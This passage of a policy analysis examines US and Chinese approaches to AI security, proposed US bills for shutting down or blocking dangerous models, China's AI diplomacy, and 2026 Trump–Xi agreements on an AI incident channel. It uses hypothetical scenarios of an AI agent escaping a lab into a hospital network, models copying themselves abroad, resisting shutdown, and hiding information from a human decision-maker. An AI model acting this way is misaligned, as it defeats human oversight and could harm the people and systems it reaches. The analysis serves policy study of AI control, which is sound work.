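Both countries also give security reasons for measures that do not address how a model itself behaves. NSPM-11 orders closer work with companies to protect advanced AI from theft. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that guarding a model's weights against a rival state also keeps them from terrorists, so a government can make others safer while pursuing only its own security. But guarding the building that holds a model does not stop the model from misbehaving inside it. They conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on what a government says it is protecting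 than on how it describes the threat and which measures it takes.

Members of Congress have proposed measures aimed more directly at control. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues compare three broader bills, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

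None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

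## What the doctrine means for cooperation with other countries

Strict limits on American labs, like those in the SAFE AI Act, would be easier to pass in Washington if Chinese labs accepted similar ones. China's leaders say they want to work with other countries on AI risks, and since 2023 they have told foreign governments that AI must always stay under human control. But they use different wording with their own officials, so a foreign negotiator has to judge which wording better predicts what China would do.

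### Common security abroad, political security at home

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. It calls for human control, "AI for good" (智能向善), testing according to risk, and security that is common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, 2025) applies those four adjectives to AI. Common security means that no country builds its safety on another's insecurity and that small countries have an equal say. Comprehensive security covers sovereignty, data, algorithms and computing power together. Cooperative security relies on dialogue, with the United Nations at the centre. Sustainable security relies on development that removes the causes of conflict.

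Liu Shiqiang and Xu, who work at a school of Marxism in Chengdu, write that the core of the holistic concept is promoting security through development (以发展促安全). They never mention political security, which the Party calls the root. Chinese officials who followed this account would be ignoring the 2025 white paper, which tells them to start from political security in every field.

When China addresses other countries, its counterpart to political security is sovereignty. The Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems. Liu Shiqiang and Xu call the security of "digital sovereignty" the fundamental precondition (根本前提) of AI security, and the doctrine uses the same word, *genben* ("fundamental"), for political security. By digital sovereignty they mean a state's supreme and exclusive power over everything digital within its jurisdiction.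 A foreign government can sign a text about sovereignty without endorsing Party rule, but it will then find it harder to object when Beijing decides what chatbots in China may say about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

Chinese diplomats also oppose stretching the concept of national security too far, mostly in reference to American controls on chips. Liu Shiqiang and Xu accuse the United States of building technology alliances along ideological lines and blockading China. In the same article, they count self-reliant computing infrastructure as part of AI security. These positions are consistent if the complaint is only about restricting other countries, but the Chinese government lists twenty security fields of its own, which weakens its argument that others define national security too broadly.

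In July 2026, Xi called for preventing loss of control in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The speech was aimed at foreigners and avoided the Party's vocabulary. He asked how humans should get along with machines that begin to think, how to guarantee security when algorithms take part in decisions, and how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. In November, the People's Daily column *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) opened with these questions. This brought them to a domestic audience, but the column's subject was the "people's line of defence" (人民防线) in cybersecurity, which has little to do with thinking machines. Chinese security agencies use the phrase for enlisting citizens against spies and other threats.

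In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a year later China Economic Review reported that it had 29 founding nations. In early November 2026 China's legislature approved an agreement on setting up an international AI organisation, presumably this one. Liu Shiqiang and Xu describe such projects as public goods for developing countries, and their examples include a supercomputer centre that China built in Zimbabwe. TC260's latest framework calls for international consensus on catastrophic risks, but if most members join to get computing power and training, the organisation will probably spend more on those than on testing whether models resist shutdown.

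### Why loss of control suits agreement

If an AI system copied itself out of a data centre in Shanghai and on to servers around the world, neither the Chinese nor the American government would gain anything it could use. Loss of control differs in this way from a cyberweapon, which benefits one country at another's expense. Both governments can say they want people to stay in control of AI without giving up a political principle.

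A bare promise to keep AI under control is also worth little, because each country is only promising to do what it already wants. An agreement becomes valuable when it gets governments to do things they would not do alone, such as warning a rival about an accident or delaying a model for more tests. Delay is the hardest, because a country that does not wait keeps the advantage for itself while everyone shares the danger.

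A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why two rival countries might skip safety tests that would benefit both. Suppose a country that spends three extra months testing its models loses 10 points of advantage over its rival and makes an escape one percentage point less likely. Each country would lose 600 points if a model escaped, wherever the escape began. A country that tests alone gains 6 points of safety but loses 10 of advantage, so it skips the tests. If both test, neither loses ground, and each gains 12 points of safety, 6 from its own tests and 6 from the other's. But a country would gain 16 points if only its rival tested, 6 of safety and 10 of advantage. An agreement therefore needs some way for each side to check that the other is testing, which is difficult when the models are inside private labs.

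Content is a worse subject for agreement because the Chinese and American governments disagree about what is harmful. Chinese rules prohibit an accurate answer about the killing of protesters in 1989, while American evaluators, following the 2025 Action Plan, check whether models refuse to give such answers. Under a shared test, the same answer would have to both pass and fail.

China and the United States each see the other as the threat to their data. China restricts exports of important data, and since April 2025 the United States has restricted Chinese access to bulk sensitive personal data about Americans. Officials could agree on technical standards for protecting data from criminals, but they would be very unlikely to help each other collect it.

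### What the law lets them share

An incident report might have to cross several legal barriers. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test at a lab in Hangzhou and enters the network of an American hospital through an unknown flaw in widely used software. The hospital would want to know how the agent got in, what it changed, how to recognise it and whether copies remain.

The lab's logs might contain important data, which the lab could not send abroad without a security assessment. The Data Security Law also bars the lab from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. Under Chinese rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, the lab could tell the software's maker about the flaw but could not tell the hospital, because companies may not share information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the maker. If the authorities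 classified the incident as a state secret, an engineer who described it to a colleague overseas would risk prison.

Test results raise similar problems. A full report on a model's ability to make pathogens or attack networks could guide misuse, so both governments have good reason to keep parts of it secret. American officials could not explain the result of a classified hacking test without revealing how the test works.

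These laws restrict companies and scientists much more than they restrict the leaders, who can authorise a disclosure whenever they want. The main obstacle to a channel between governments is therefore willingness. Chinese officials would have to tell a rival about a failure at a national champion, and they have learned from the doctrine that a technical problem can become a political one. American officials would face an embarrassing decision too, but if they stayed silent, the press or a court case would be more likely to expose the incident than in China.

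Nuclear safety offers a precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The country has to report what happened, when and where, along with other information relevant to limiting the harm, but it does not have to reveal the design of a weapon. A similar convention for AI could cover the time of the incident, the kind of behaviour, the networks the system reached and whether anyone had stopped it. China could report all of this without releasing the weights or training data of the Hangzhou lab's model.

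### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI moved up their agenda. In a commentary on Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) credits that meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

In September, heads of American AI companies called for slower development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China dismissed the idea while warning that AI threatened the country's political, economic and social stability. The refusal follows from the doctrine, which treats falling behind as a danger in itself. It also follows from China's position in the race, since a slowdown that left American chip controls in place would preserve the American lead.

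Washington had not offered a treaty for Beijing to reject. When Xi urged human control of AI at the White House on 24 September, Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China's answer to a company executive is weak evidence of how it would respond to a formal proposal that bound both countries and eased the chip controls. Xi says people can keep AI under control without slowing it down. He may be right, but if models improve faster than the methods for controlling them, he will have to choose between control and speed.

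At the September summit, the US and China agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the agreements, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

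The American and Chinese accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ much more. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only general remarks on AI from both leaders. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

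| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "SI" risks and benefits; next exchange "by November" | AI risks and benefits; next exchange "in November" |
| Incidents (September) | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI incidents" |
| AI in general (November) | Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation | Xi called for joint work against AI security risks, and for AI to stay under human control; Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence |
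| Military AI (November) | Humans always involved; no autonomous "major military actions" | Not mentioned |

The matching September statements suggest that officials negotiated the wording line by line. In November, each government seems to have described the talks as it liked. China may have agreed to the military point and preferred not to publicise a limit on its armed forces, so Xinhua's silence doesn't prove Bessent wrong. But in November 2024, China and the United States both announced a similar commitment, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work.

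Even a detailed military agreement would not address most of the loss-of-control problem. An officer who approves a strike does not control the system if the model that recommended the strike hid information from him. The agreement also would not apply to an agent that escapes from a civilian lab.

Competition continued throughout the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent overseas. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, though he insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement but does not say what the guardrails would require. Neither Bessent's remarks nor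 Xinhua's readout mentions a meeting of the new dialogue, although its next round was due that month.

### A real opening or only diplomacy

Optimists can point out that Xi called for human control in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen within about four months. His repetition of the point makes it safer for Chinese officials and scientists to work on the subject with foreigners. Cai's *Shared safety responsibility* describes guardrails as a shared responsibility of China and the United States, and Fudan University calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Chinese scholars rarely contradict their government's diplomacy in public, so their optimism is weak evidence, but some outsiders share part of it. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no major breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from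 escalating.

The optimists' best argument is that both governments now have information to share through the channel. American labs have to report rogue behaviour to the Super Intelligence Force, and China's national emergency plan covers AI incidents. Diplomatic language can also influence domestic policy later. The 2023 Initiative included the phrase about keeping AI under human control, and two years later TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles.

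Sceptics can answer that if the leadership meant a phrase in use since 2023, it would have made a test compulsory by now. China's chatbot rules still require no test for loss of control, and the security minister left it off his list of AI risks. Beijing can also benefit from talking about human control without acting on it. The language appeals to countries that China wants in its new organisation, and it makes China look responsible beside the American president. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) says he has repeatedly dismissed fears about AI. The government seems to have backed CnAISDA mainly for international discussions, which is consistent with the sceptics' view. Even when China praised the September dialogue, it emphasised development, calling the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway'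 for advancing AI* (2026).

The sceptics are currently more accurate about China's binding rules, and the optimists about how the leadership's language has changed. More speeches will not show which side is right, because Xi would give them either way. He is due to meet Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and foreign governments would learn almost nothing new from another statement there about human control.

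China's mandatory standard for AI agents will be much more informative, because a compulsory shutdown test would burden Chinese companies for the sake of the principle that Xi promotes abroad. A standard without such a test would support the sceptics' view, as would a Chinese refusal to discuss loss of control in the dialogue unless the United States first lifted its chip controls. But a request for relief from those controls as part of a larger bargain would be ordinary negotiation.

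The first use of the incident channel will also help to show which of the two views is right, depending on who reports what. A Chinese complaint about an escaped American model would be weak evidence, because it would carry little political risk for China and Chinese state media already publish such complaints. Sceptics would have trouble explaining a prompt Chinese report about a Chinese model, since China would be exposing its own failure. If nobody uses the channel, that will be harder to interpret, since it could mean that nothing serious has happened or that nobody wanted to call.

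Governments can start cooperating before an accident happens. CAICT and its American counterpart, CAISI, could each run the same shutdown test on an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, then compare methods and results. Both can already download the weights, so neither would have to send the other a model or private data. The test has no obvious military value and doesn't involve political content. If Beijing refused even this, it would be hard to keep believing that its language about human control was an offer to cooperate.
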